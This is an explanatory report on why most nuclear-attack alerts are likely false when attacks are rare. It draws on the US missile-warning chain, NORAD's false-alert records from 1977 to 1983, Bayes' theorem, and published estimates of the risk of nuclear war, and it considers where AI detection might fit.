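# The base-rate problem in AI detection of nuclear attack

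## How a missile attack warning is produced, and where AI enters

Nuclear-armed states run early-warning systems of satellites, radars and command posts meant to detect incoming missiles. If such a system is 99.9% accurate and reports a nuclear attack, how likely is it that an attack is under way?

The probability that an alert is real depends on both the detector's accuracy and how often attacks happen, which statisticians call the base rate. Nuclear attack is so rare that even a very good detector may produce alerts that are nearly all false. Armed forces are now turning to artificial intelligence (AI) to improve detection, which should lower the error rates. Calculating whether it can lower them enough to matter with so small a base rate has to start from what a warning consists of.

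### From satellite to President

The American warning chain has the fullest public record. It normally starts when the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, in high orbit, detect infrared light from a burning rocket motor. The United States began deploying these satellites in 2011 and is already building their successors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Software on the ground compares the infrared signature with those of known missiles and calculates a launch point and heading. It also joins successive readings into a track, the record of a moving object that may or may not be a missile. A squadron in Colorado accepted new processing software in September 2025, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* (2025).

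Operators then look at the result. Marsh's 1985 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, described them checking the data at every step and calling the sensor site to confirm what their screens showed.

Radars supply the second reading. They track the missile as a solid object and do not depend on its heat, so reflected sunlight that causes a false alarm on a satellite should not cause one on a radar. The rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must agree is called dual phenomenology. It still governs the system that combines all the warning data for the President. The Congressional Research Service describes the rule as a requirement for "two independent information sources using different physical principles".

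A series of conference calls follows. The best account is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two US senators who investigated two false alerts from June 1980. At the first sign of a threat, or of merely ambiguous data, duty officers at four command posts open a Missile Display Conference. One post is the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. Its staff check whether the object is already in the catalogue of orbiting objects, whether the sun is unusually active, and whether intelligence officers knew of a planned test.

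If NORAD's commander judges that the threat may be real, a Threat Assessment Conference follows. It brings in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and starts measures to protect the forces, like preparing aircraft to take off. The last stage, the Missile Attack Conference, brings in the President.

Each successive stage is reached far less often. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, most of them prompted by physical events that sensors had detected. Over the same eighteen months, officers called 147 display conferences to evaluate a possible threat to North America (78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980). There were four threat assessment conferences, about one for every 37 of those evaluations, and no missile attack conference. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*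 (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reviews the record in its appendix and reports no known missile attack conference up to that time.

All of this describes the 1980s. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the procedures had stayed much the same since about 1975, which may be right, but more recent official descriptions are less detailed. A separate Congressional Research Service paper on the authority to launch mentions only an emergency conference between the President and military leaders. It doesn't name stages or give criteria for moving between them.

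### The minutes available

Marsh also timed each step in the chain. The table shows the time left after each step, starting from flight times of 30 minutes for a land-based missile and 12 minutes for a submarine-launched one.

| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 12 |
| First detection and initial report | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluation as threat or no threat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
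| Wait for a second kind of sensor | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| Assessment by NORAD's commander | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Time needed to carry out a launch order | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Left for the President | 14 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

In the slowest submarine case, the steps take 16 minutes and the flight takes 12, so the missile lands before the process ends. These calculations use the longest flight times in Marsh's ranges, which are 25 to 30 minutes for a land-based missile and 9 to 12 for a submarine-launched one. With the shortest flight times, the same subtraction leaves 9 to 16 minutes for a land-based missile and none for a submarine-launched one. That brings the thesis close to some analysts' estimate, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that a President would have less than ten minutes. Lower-ranking officers on the warning team in Colorado have only three minutes to call a missile real or false,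 according to a broadcast with the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair (Ideastream Public Media, 2017).

These limits matter only if the President wants to keep the option of launching on warning, that is, before the incoming weapons explode. About 6 to 10 minutes pass before NORAD completes its assessment, and 3 to 7 of those minutes are spent waiting for the missile to come within reach of a second sensor. Faster software could help in the remaining minutes, but it could not shorten that wait.

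### Four different events

The phrase "detecting an attack" loosely covers four different events in the warning chain: a sensor reading, a missile launch, a launch towards one's own country, and a nuclear attack. Their base rates differ greatly.

Sensors produce many readings that have nothing to do with missiles. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes a case from October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered a spent rocket body as a submarine-launched missile and a threat assessment conference followed. The rocket body was about to fall out of orbit.

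Launches are less common than readings, but they are not rare. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) quotes a Space Force general as saying that the unit responsible for missile warning had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events over two years. Nearly all of those launches were part of other countries' tests or wars.

Determining whether a missile is headed toward one's own territory takes longer than detecting its launch. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired missiles from near the Kurile Islands as part of troop training. The sensors correctly detected the launches, but the possible paths for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a memorandum released through the National Security Archive, the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles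 had landed in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

Even a missile that really is heading for one's own side may not be nuclear. No country has ever been attacked with a nuclear missile. The unit Grim described had helped defend American and allied forces in the Middle East against more than 500 Iranian weapons, all of them conventional.

A detector could recognise every launch on Earth without a mistake and still not help determine whether a particular launch opens a nuclear war. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, makes this point about AI, arguing that software may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether one is a threat.

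Some alerts do not begin with a sensor reading. In November 1979, simulated data got into NORAD's live computers and produced signs of a mass raid. In June 1980, a faulty circuit put the digit 2 at random into messages that should have shown zero missiles. NORAD's spokesmen told Senators Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment might transmit false information two or three times a year.

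### Measuring a detector

"99.9% accurate" can mean several things, and the differences between them are large when the event is rare. The counts below are invented, but are on roughly the scale that Grim reported. They are for a detector that sorts 20,000 infrared events over two years, of which 2,000 are missile launches.

| | Launch | No launch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,980 | 18 | 1,998 |
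| No alert | 20 | 17,982 | 18,002 |
| Total | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |

The base rate of real launches is 2,000 / 20,000 = 10%. The hit rate is the share of real launches that the detector reports, 1,980 / 2,000 = 99%. The false-positive rate is the share of other events that it wrongly reports, 18 / 18,000 = 0.1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are true, 1,980 / 1,998 = 99.1%. An officer with an alert on the screen needs to know the precision, which is high here largely because launches are common. If only two of the 20,000 events had been launches, the same false-positive rate would still have produced about 20 false alerts, and most alerts would have been wrong.

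The false-alert rate is the number of false alerts per year, here 18 / 2 = 9. It is usually safer to quote than the false-positive rate, which depends on what one divides by. Two years contain 1,051,200 minutes, so scoring the same detector by the minute instead of by the event lowers its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 18 / 1,051,200, or about 0.0017%. The detector is no better, and the officers still get nine false alerts a year.

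Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is the least useful of these figures. In the table it is (1,980 + 17,982) / 20,000 = 99.8%, but a detector that never raised an alert would score 90% on the same events. For nuclear missile attack, such a detector would have been right every day so far, because no attack has occurred.

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more launches but also causes more false alerts. Hart and Goldwater described this trade-off in the satellites of 1980, which had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch but not so sensitive that they overwhelmed their operators. They called the balance "a continuing problem". A better detector eases the trade-off, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

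A false-alert rate also depends on which stage of the warning chain counts as an alert, and it means little unless that stage is named. Earlier researchers had counted every conference called to evaluate a possible threat as a false alarm, which by Hart and Goldwater's figures gives 78 for 1979 alone. Marsh counted only displays that wrongly showed missiles on course for defended territory, and found six from 1978 to 1980, or two a year. The two annual rates differ by a factor of 39, although they describe the same system in the same period.

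### Three jobs for AI

AI could enter this chain in three places. The most modest use is filtering tracks, where software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard tracks that are not missiles. Agahi adds a related use, detecting odd patterns in sensor data that indicate faulty equipment. Filtering affects the false-positive rate at the bottom of the chain, where there are many readings and developers have examples to learn from.

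A more ambitious use of AI is sensor fusion, in which software combines satellite, radar and other data into one assessment. The warning system already does this by simpler means. In a recent call for bids, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asks companies for AI tools that merge radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports, with responses due by 24 September 2026. Alerts are to include confidence scores, and data should reach the display within five seconds of arrival, preferably two. The tools must be able to serve human analysts or feed automated workflows.

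The solicitation concerns space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes it as a missile-defence project for operators who must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. A false alert there may waste an interceptor, so an alert threshold that suits missile defence could be far too low for a warning that goes to a President. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has undertaken to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a President's decision on nuclear use. In December 2025, however, the United States joined Russia, France and Britain in voting against a United Nations resolution that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9.

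The remaining job is to use intelligence to estimate, before any missile is launched, whether an attack is likely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) lists intelligence analysis and decision support among the current uses of AI, and warns that AI could influence how leaders interpret warnings and judge an adversary's intentions. Unlike filtering and fusion, this work changes the base-rate estimate that officers use to interpret every later alert.

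Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that, during the Cold War, NORAD in effect gave strategic intelligence the same weight as the satellites and the radars. Positive indications from any two of the three justified a high-confidence assessment, so an intelligence estimate could make up for a missing radar track. Blair warned that in a tense period, a single false alarm from one sensor might therefore have been enough to convince NORAD that a Soviet attack had begun.

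## Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

NORAD treated any two of intelligence, satellites and radars as sufficient, which was a rough way to combine a prior estimate with new evidence. Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, does this exactly. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies the theorem to the American warning system, treating probability as a degree of belief in each possibility (attack or no attack, signal or no signal). The evidence behind these probabilities may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy". The theorem itself is exact, so we derive it before putting doubtful numbers into it.

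### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Let A stand for an attack under way and E for an alert from the detector. P(A | E) is then the probability of an attack given an alert, and Bayes' theorem states that

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

The same rule gives the probability that there is no attack despite the alert:

P(no A | E) = P(E | no A) × P(no A) / P(E)

Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E), the overall probability of an alert, and leaves

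P(A | E) / P(no A | E) = (P(A) / P(no A)) × (P(E | A) / P(E | no A))

In words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and odds of a to b are a probability of a / (a + b). The likelihood ratio of an alert is its probability if there is an attack divided by its probability if there is none. For a detector that either raises an alert or does not, this is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate.

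Engineers can raise a detector's likelihood ratio, but they do not control the prior odds, which depend on how often states attack one another.

### One attack a century

Suppose that a nuclear attack comes once a century on average, so that λ, the average number of attacks per year, is 0.01. This rate is a placeholder, since no such attack has happened and nobody can measure the real rate directly. Suppose also that a detector produces one result for each ten-minute window, or 6 × 24 × 365 = 52,560 results a year, and that each attack falls within one window. Finally, suppose that the detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alert in 0.1% of the windows without one.

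The prior probability of an attack in any one window is 0.01 / 52,560, or 1 in 5,256,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives

(1 / 5,255,999) × 990 = 1 / 5,309

There are about 5,309 false alerts for each true one, so the probability that an attack is under way, given an alert, is about 1 in 5,310, or 0.019%. Although the detector classifies 99.9% of windows correctly, an officer who receives an alert should still think an attack very unlikely.

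The same result is easier to see as a count. Over 10,000 years, the assumptions give these average totals:

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 525,600 | 525,699 |
| No alert | 1 | 525,074,300 | 525,074,301 |
| Total windows | 100 | 525,599,900 | 525,600,000 |

Over 10,000 years, the detector catches 99 attacks and misses one. But it also checks more than 525 million windows in which no attack occurs. It raises a false alert in 0.1% of them, which produces more than 525,000 false alerts, compared with 99 real ones.

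An alert from this detector makes an attack 990 times as probable as it was before. For an attack to be as likely as not, an alert would have to be about 5.3 million times as probable during an attack as during peace, which is 5,309 times the detector's actual ratio.

### From windows to years

Because a false-positive rate depends on the length of the window, it is simpler to count alerts by the year.

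Let s be the hit rate. In an average year the detector raises sλ true alerts. It also raises some number of false ones, f, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of attack-free windows. Precision is the true alerts as a share of all alerts:

precision = sλ / (sλ + f)

The number of windows no longer appears in the formula, and the odds that an alert is true are sλ to f. In the century example, there are sλ = 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 true alerts a year and f = 0.001 × 52,560 = 52.56 false ones. Precision is therefore 0.0099 / 52.5699 = 0.00019, or 1 in 5,310 as before.

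This formula needs only long-run averages. Barrett and colleagues made a stronger assumption in their model of accidental war, treating false alarms as independent random events with a constant average rate (a Poisson process). On that assumption, the chance of at least one false alert on a given day in the century example is 1 − e^(−52.56/365), or about 13%. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives a detector's false alarm as an example of randomness that further study cannot remove. Analysts may know the rate well and still not know whether an alarm will come on a particular day.

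Real false alerts also come in clusters. During the fault of 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles, then more eighteen seconds later. The display then cleared before showing a different kind of missile. Counting by windows might give several false alerts for this fault, while counting by incidents gives one. Incidents are the sensible unit for f because officers have to decide once per incident.

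### How rare false alerts would have to be

Rearranging the formula gives the false-alert rate that a chosen precision p allows:

f = sλ × (1 − p) / p

With the assumed attack rate and hit rate, this gives:

| Precision wanted | False alerts allowed per year | About one every | Reduction needed from 52.56 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | year | 54-fold |
| 10% | 0.089 | 11 years | 590-fold |
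| 50% | 0.0099 | 101 years | 5,309-fold |
| 90% | 0.0011 | 909 years | 47,800-fold |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 525,600-fold |

If attacks happen about once a century, the system can raise only about one false alert a century for an alert to be as likely true as false. For 99% of alerts to be true, it can raise only about one false alert every 10,000 years.

Raising the hit rate barely improves precision. A detector that caught every attack, with the same number of false alerts, would have a precision of 0.01 / 52.57, or 1 in 5,257 instead of 1 in 5,310. Cutting false alerts tenfold at the original hit rate would raise precision to 1 in 532.

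A detector can gain precision even while missing more attacks. One that caught only half of all attacks but raised a hundredth as many false alerts would have a precision of 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.5256), or 1 in 106. No commander would accept a detector that missed half of all attacks.

### The American record, 1977 to 1983

The published American record allows the formula to be tried on a real system. Marsh obtained these counts from NORAD:

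| Year | Missile Display Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 999 | 6 |

There was no Missile Attack Conference. NORAD also recorded 17,796 routine display conferences over the seven years, which Marsh left out of the analysis.

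If each display conference on a possible threat counts as an alert, the false-alert rate was 999 / 7 = 142.7 a year. Assuming one attack a century and a 99% hit rate, precision at this stage is 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 142.7), or about 1 in 14,400. Threat assessment conferences had a false-alert rate of 6 / 7 = 0.857 a year, so their precision is 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.857), or 1.1%, with about 87 false alerts for each true one.

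Both figures are estimates that depend on an assumed attack rate, λ. In the record, none of the 999 conferences, and none of the six, concerned a real attack. When false alerts greatly outnumber true ones, precision is almost proportional to λ, so an attack rate of one in a thousand years would make the two figures about 1 in 144,000 and 1 in 870.

The 53 false alerts a year in the century example are near the low end of what NORAD recorded at its first stage, so the example slightly understates how many false alerts that stage produced.

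These counts need care, however, because officers could open a display conference to examine something without believing that an attack was under way. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Defensive Watch* (1985), the Pentagon's command centre opened one whenever NORAD's sensors detected a missile launch. Even a threat assessment conference could be a formality. On 3 June 1980, the duty officer called one after all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater found that its purpose was to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

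NORAD's figure for 1978 is probably too low. Its table lists two threat assessment conferences for the whole year, but *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978), a note dated 21 June, describes a seven-minute conference that afternoon as the third of the year. William Odom was then military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Adding one missing conference would raise f to one a year and lower precision to 1 in 102, which changes little here. But the discrepancy suggests that even the official count of a rare and serious event can be wrong by a third or more in a given year.

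The rates also changed. Display conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold, which Marsh attributed to more sensitive sensors that operators were still calibrating, more Soviet missile tests, and new Joint Chiefs of Staff criteria for calling a conference. Threat assessment conferences meanwhile fell from two a year to none. Luck is a poor explanation for that drop, because if the true rate had stayed at two a year, the chance of three years without one would have been e^(−6), or 0.25%. Marsh pointed to a change in procedure. By 1985, if the sensor site did not confirm what NORAD's screens showed, the commander would probably stop and look for a fault at headquarters instead of calling the next conference.

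The average of 0.857 therefore combines two different periods. At the earlier rate of two false alerts a year, precision at the second stage would be 1 in 203. There were no false alerts to count in the later period.

### What the stages achieve

Officers discarded 993 of 999 alerts between the first conference and the next, leaving 6. In the odds form, passing this review counts as further evidence of an attack. Assuming every real attack would have passed, a real attack was 166.5 times as likely to pass as a false alert (999 / 6). The odds of a real attack were 1 to 14,416 at the first stage, so they were 1 to 86.6 at the second (14,416 / 166.5).

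The calls to sensor sites and the check against the catalogue of orbiting objects help because they provide new information, which could distinguish a missile from a fault or a piece of debris. Even a senior committee would not change the odds by looking at the same screen again.

Experience with a particular fault also helps officers recognize a false alarm. On 6 June 1980, NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as three days earlier, to find the cause of that day's failure, when the false missiles reappeared. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) describes the data as almost identical to those of 3 June. This time officers resolved the matter without a threat assessment conference.

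Staging also allows minor responses to a weak warning and reserves major ones for a strong warning. But on both days in June, bomber crews started their engines on the first indications, before the review was complete, because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the ground force at any sign of missile attack. Hart and Goldwater reported that SAC then changed the instructions, so that under most conditions the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

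Staging adds a chance that officers will dismiss a real attack. If they would wrongly dismiss one in ten, the hit rate at the second stage would fall from 99% to 89%. Nobody could detect this drop from years of peacetime conferences, because no real attack has ever gone through the review.

Seven years without a Missile Attack Conference, the last stage, is too short a record to put a useful limit on how often a false one might occur. For a conference to be as likely real as false, false ones could occur no more than about once a century. Even at several times that rate, seven years without one would be unsurprising.

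### The base-rate fallacy

In the century example, the chance of an alert given no attack is 0.1%, but the chance of no attack given an alert is 5,309 / 5,310, or 99.98%. People who confuse the two commit the base-rate fallacy. They reason that because the detector gives a false alert in only one of every thousand quiet windows, this alert has only a one in a thousand chance of being false.

*Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (Hair, 2012) gives an example from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Suppose a telescope collects a million brief radio signals, ten of them artificial, and software misclassifies 0.1% of each kind. It will flag the ten artificial signals and about 1,000 natural ones, so a flagged signal has about a 1% chance of being artificial. Someone who ignored the base rate would put the chance at 99.9%. If the false-positive rate were a thousand times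 lower, the software would flag about one natural signal along with the ten artificial ones, and about 91% of flagged signals would be artificial.

The mistake is easy to make because the two probabilities are nearly equal when the event is common. If half of all windows contained attacks, the century detector's precision would be 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.001), or 99.9%. A developer who tests a detector on equal numbers of launches and other events will see a figure like this. That figure may be correct for the test, but it does not apply to a warning centre where almost no window contains an attack.

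The base-rate problem also affects searches for terrorist plots. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* cites a rough calculation by the security specialist Bruce Schneier for programmes that comb through phone records, location data and social networks. Schneier estimated that they might produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat they uncover.

Military language can blur the distinction. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described being woken at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 for the Mount Hebo alert. A radar had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast, and NORAD kept repeating "we have high confidence in the system". NORAD was describing whether the radar was working, but a listener with four or five minutes left could easily have thought it meant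 a missile was coming.

The duty officer at the Pentagon considered another call that would have brought in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom had reasoned similarly in the June 1978 case. The radar involved was among the last in the warning sequence, and earlier sensors should have detected a real attack first, so an attack was very unlikely from the start.

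Relying only on the base rate is also a mistake. In the century example, an officer who dismissed every alert would be right 5,309 times out of 5,310, but would miss the one real attack, which the system exists to detect. Hart and Goldwater were uneasy about this. They noticed an air of confusion after officers had identified the June 1980 data as false, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data.

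### The argument, step by step

The case against relying on nuclear attack alerts can now be set out in full:

1. Nuclear attack is very rare.
2. No one can make false alerts rarer than attacks.
3. The alert is the main evidence available to the people who must judge it.
4. Therefore most alerts are false, and any particular alert is probably false.
5. Therefore relying on alerts is dangerous.

The argument uses mathematics only to conclude that most alerts are false. By the rate formula, precision is below one half exactly when f is greater than sλ, meaning that false alerts outnumber detected attacks. So if false alerts are at least as common as attacks, and the detector misses even a few attacks, most alerts are false.

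The rarity of attack makes the claim about false alerts believable, but the proof does not need it as a separate premise. A system with one false alert a decade would have a precision of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.1) = 91% if attacks came every year, but only 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.1) = 9% if they came once a century. How rare attacks are is an empirical question, and the answer may change sharply in a crisis.

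The claim that no one can make false alerts rarer than attacks is also empirical, and it is stronger than the historical record supports. At the assumed attack rate, the 999 display conferences and six threat assessment conferences show that false alerts at those stages were far more common than attacks, but not that they must remain so. No law of probability sets a minimum for f, and if two sensors fail independently, requiring both to agree can lower it greatly. Whether AI could lower f far enough is an engineering question that can't be settled with Bayes' theorem.

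If most alerts are false, a particular alert is probably false too, provided that the alert is the main evidence of an attack. Precision is an average over all alerts, so it applies to a particular alert only if officers know nothing else that sets it apart. They usually know a good deal more. On 3 June 1980, the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers on the display didn't follow any pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different things. This evidence put the probability of attack far below the 1.1% average for a threat assessment conference.

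Additional evidence can also raise the probability that an attack is real. Marsh argued that a large number of missiles makes the judgement easier, since a massive launch strongly indicates a real attack. This holds if faults rarely imitate massive launches. The simulated data of November 1979 did imitate one, which limits how strongly the size of a raid can indicate a real attack.

Whether it is dangerous to rely on alerts that are mostly false depends on what people do when an alert comes and how much harm a mistake does, neither of which is a mathematical question. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American points out, and people sensibly keep them because a false one is a small inconvenience. Starting a bomber's engines is fairly similar, and a commander can recall a bomber even after take-off, but no one can recall a land-based missile.

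The yearly rate of mistaken launches is the false-alert rate multiplied by the chance that leaders launch in response to a false alert. In the century example, which has 52.56 false alerts a year, there would be 0.053 mistaken launches a year, or one every 19 years, if leaders launched on one false alert in a thousand. To keep mistaken launches rarer than the assumed one attack per century, leaders would have to launch on fewer than one false alert in 5,256.

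Estimates from the real record depend heavily on which alerts are counted. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to study a policy of launch on warning. They concluded that a long crisis had about an even chance of producing a false alarm serious enough to set off a nuclear strike. In earlier work, Crissey and Sennott had counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. Marsh counted only the six threat assessment conferences and spread them over six years, though NORAD's table covers seven. Even with this much narrower count, Marsh calculated that if a President retaliated on a single, unconfirmed warning, the expected wait for an accidental nuclear war could be as short as one year.

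## How likely an attack is before any alert

Every precision figure so far is based on an assumed rate of one nuclear attack a century. If that rate is ten times too high, most of those figures are also about ten times too high.

### A record with no attacks in it

Analysts usually get a base rate by counting past cases. The only nuclear attacks came from aircraft in 1945, when only one country had nuclear weapons, so nobody could retaliate in kind. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman instead starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, and compares each year since then to a coin toss. By 2021, sixty-six years had passed without a nuclear war.

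If the chance of war is p each year, the chance of sixty-six years without one is (1 − p)^66:

| Chance of nuclear war per year | Chance of 66 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 4.4% | 5% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The record of 66 years without an attack is strong evidence against a rate as high as 10% a year, but it does much less to distinguish between lower rates. Such a record is only 1.8 times as likely at 0.1% a year as at 1%, and almost as likely at 0.1% as at 0.01%.

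### Published estimates

Hellman gets further with probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that estimates the chance of a catastrophe from the partial failures that lead up to it. Concorde, for example, had never had a fatal crash before July 2000. But its tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures had punctured a fuel tank. A tyre failure and a punctured tank were the first two steps in the July 2000 crash, and analysts could have counted earlier cases of both beforehand.

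The risk of nuclear war can be estimated by counting the major crises that could lead to it. Hellman counts one in sixty-six years, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which suggests about fifteen in a thousand years. Hellman argues that at least one of those fifteen would probably end in nuclear war, so 0.1% a year is a likely lower bound. Because the world has survived so far, 10% a year is a likely upper bound. Hellman's estimate is about 1% a year, the order of magnitude between the two bounds.

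The lower bound depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and the people who managed it disagreed widely. President Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100. If one such crisis occurs every 66 years, Kennedy's odds give an annual risk of 0.5% to 0.8%, while Bundy's give 0.01 / 66 = 0.015%, or one war in 6,600 years. On Bundy's figure, the chance that fifteen crises would produce a war is 1 − 0.99^15 = 14%, and Hellman's lower bound no longer holds.

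Later evidence has not settled the matter. One Soviet submarine forced to the surface by American ships carried a nuclear torpedo, and a crew member said the captain ordered the torpedo armed. Hellman considers 25% a reasonable estimate of the chance that it would be used. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites other accounts in which the submarine never came close to firing.

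Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, applies Bayes' theorem to three routes to nuclear war: an international crisis, a mishap such as a false alarm, and a large conventional war. For the Cuban crisis, Lundgren averages Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates of the odds of war to get a prior of 21.3%. Kennedy's estimate has most of the influence on this average. A geometric mean, which treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as equally bad, would have given a prior of 6.5%. Lundgren then lowers the 21.3% prior because no war followed. Lundgren also treats the other Cold War crises as equal in total to a second Cuban crisis, and adding them lowers the figure to 7.5% for each.

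The three routes together give a 61% chance of nuclear war during the Cold War, or 2.1% a year. When Lundgren halves or doubles all ten main assumptions to make war less likely, the total falls to 16%. When he changes them to make war more likely, it rises to 95%. Spread evenly over forty-four years, these totals give a range of about 0.4% to 6.5% a year.

A single incident greatly affects the result. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Lundgren counts this as the one known mishap that someone mistook for an enemy attack, because the system had failed and Petrov had departed from procedure. Counting only the mishaps that actually happened, the chance of war by mishap is 34.9% with this incident and 14.6% without it. A reader who thinks Petrov was doing his job properly could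 reasonably prefer the lower figure.

Baum and colleagues have the most complete model but don't estimate a probability. They set out 14 scenarios for the start of a nuclear war and list 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. Estimating a probability from these incidents would require judging how close each came to war, and experts disagree about that. Baum and colleagues conclude that any figure would involve "considerable guesswork" and would probably be quite wrong.

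Hellman's and Lundgren's figures are close, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both rely heavily on the Cuban missile crisis and on Kennedy's view of it.

### From nuclear war to a surprise attack

These are estimates of nuclear war in general. For a warning system, λ is only the rate at which an adversary launches nuclear missiles at the defended country before that country has launched its own.

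Wars that the defended country starts don't count toward the probability of an attack. Neither do wars that begin with its own false alarm, because no missiles were coming when the alarm sounded. Including them would be circular, because people's belief in false alerts would raise the estimated chance that an alert is true. Wars that begin with the other side's false alarm do count. If Soviet commanders had launched because of the 1983 alert, American satellites would have detected a real attack.

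Lundgren's 61% over forty-four years corresponds roughly to a constant rate of −ln(1 − 0.609) / 44 = 0.021 wars a year. If we assume that each superpower would have fired first in half of these wars, λ for either one was about 0.011, close to the 0.01 in the century example.

That agreement is partly luck, and it holds only for an average over the whole Cold War. Most of the risk in Lundgren's model comes from crises, conventional war and the years when both sides were under pressure to launch on warning. Lundgren explicitly excludes surprise attacks in peacetime and launches by a deranged leader or someone without authority. Neither Hellman nor Baum and colleagues separately estimate the risk of a peacetime attack, so λ for an ordinary day remains an assumption.

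The chance of an attack before any alert also depends on the other side's detectors. Lundgren estimates that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis carried a 14.1% chance of nuclear war in 1962. The same crisis would have carried a 36.9% chance after 1976, when Lundgren assumes both sides were ready to launch on warning. Nearly all the increase comes from false alarms. Fewer false alerts in Moscow would therefore lower the base rate of attacks on the United States, and slightly lower the precision of American alerts.

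### How far precision moves

The table applies the century example's calculation to other attack rates, with the same 99% hit rate. Its columns use three false-alert rates: 52.56 a year, as in the example; 0.857 a year, the rate at which NORAD held threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983; and one a century. All the attack rates are assumed, and a month is thirty days.

| Assumed chance of attack | Precision at 52.56 false alerts a year | At 0.857 a year | At 0.01 a year |
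|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.0019% | 0.12% | 9% |
| Once a century | 0.019% | 1.1% | 50% |
| Once a decade | 0.19% | 10% | 91% |
| 1% within a month | 0.23% | 12% | 92% |
| One in three within a month | 7.1% | 82% | 99.8% |

In the crisis with a 1% chance of attack within a month, the detector would raise on average 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 true alerts and 52.56 × 30 / 365 = 4.32 false alerts over that month. Precision is 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 4.32) = 0.23%, or 1 in 437. An alert would still almost certainly be false, even though precision is twelve times the peacetime value.

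The last row uses the lower of Kennedy's odds, which is too high because he was speaking of war in general, not of a Soviet first strike. In such a month, an alert would probably be true if false alerts came at the rate of NORAD's threat assessment conferences, but probably false if it came from a detector with 52.56 false alerts a year. Even if an attack were certain to come during the month, that detector's precision would be only 0.99 / (0.99 + 4.32) = 19%.

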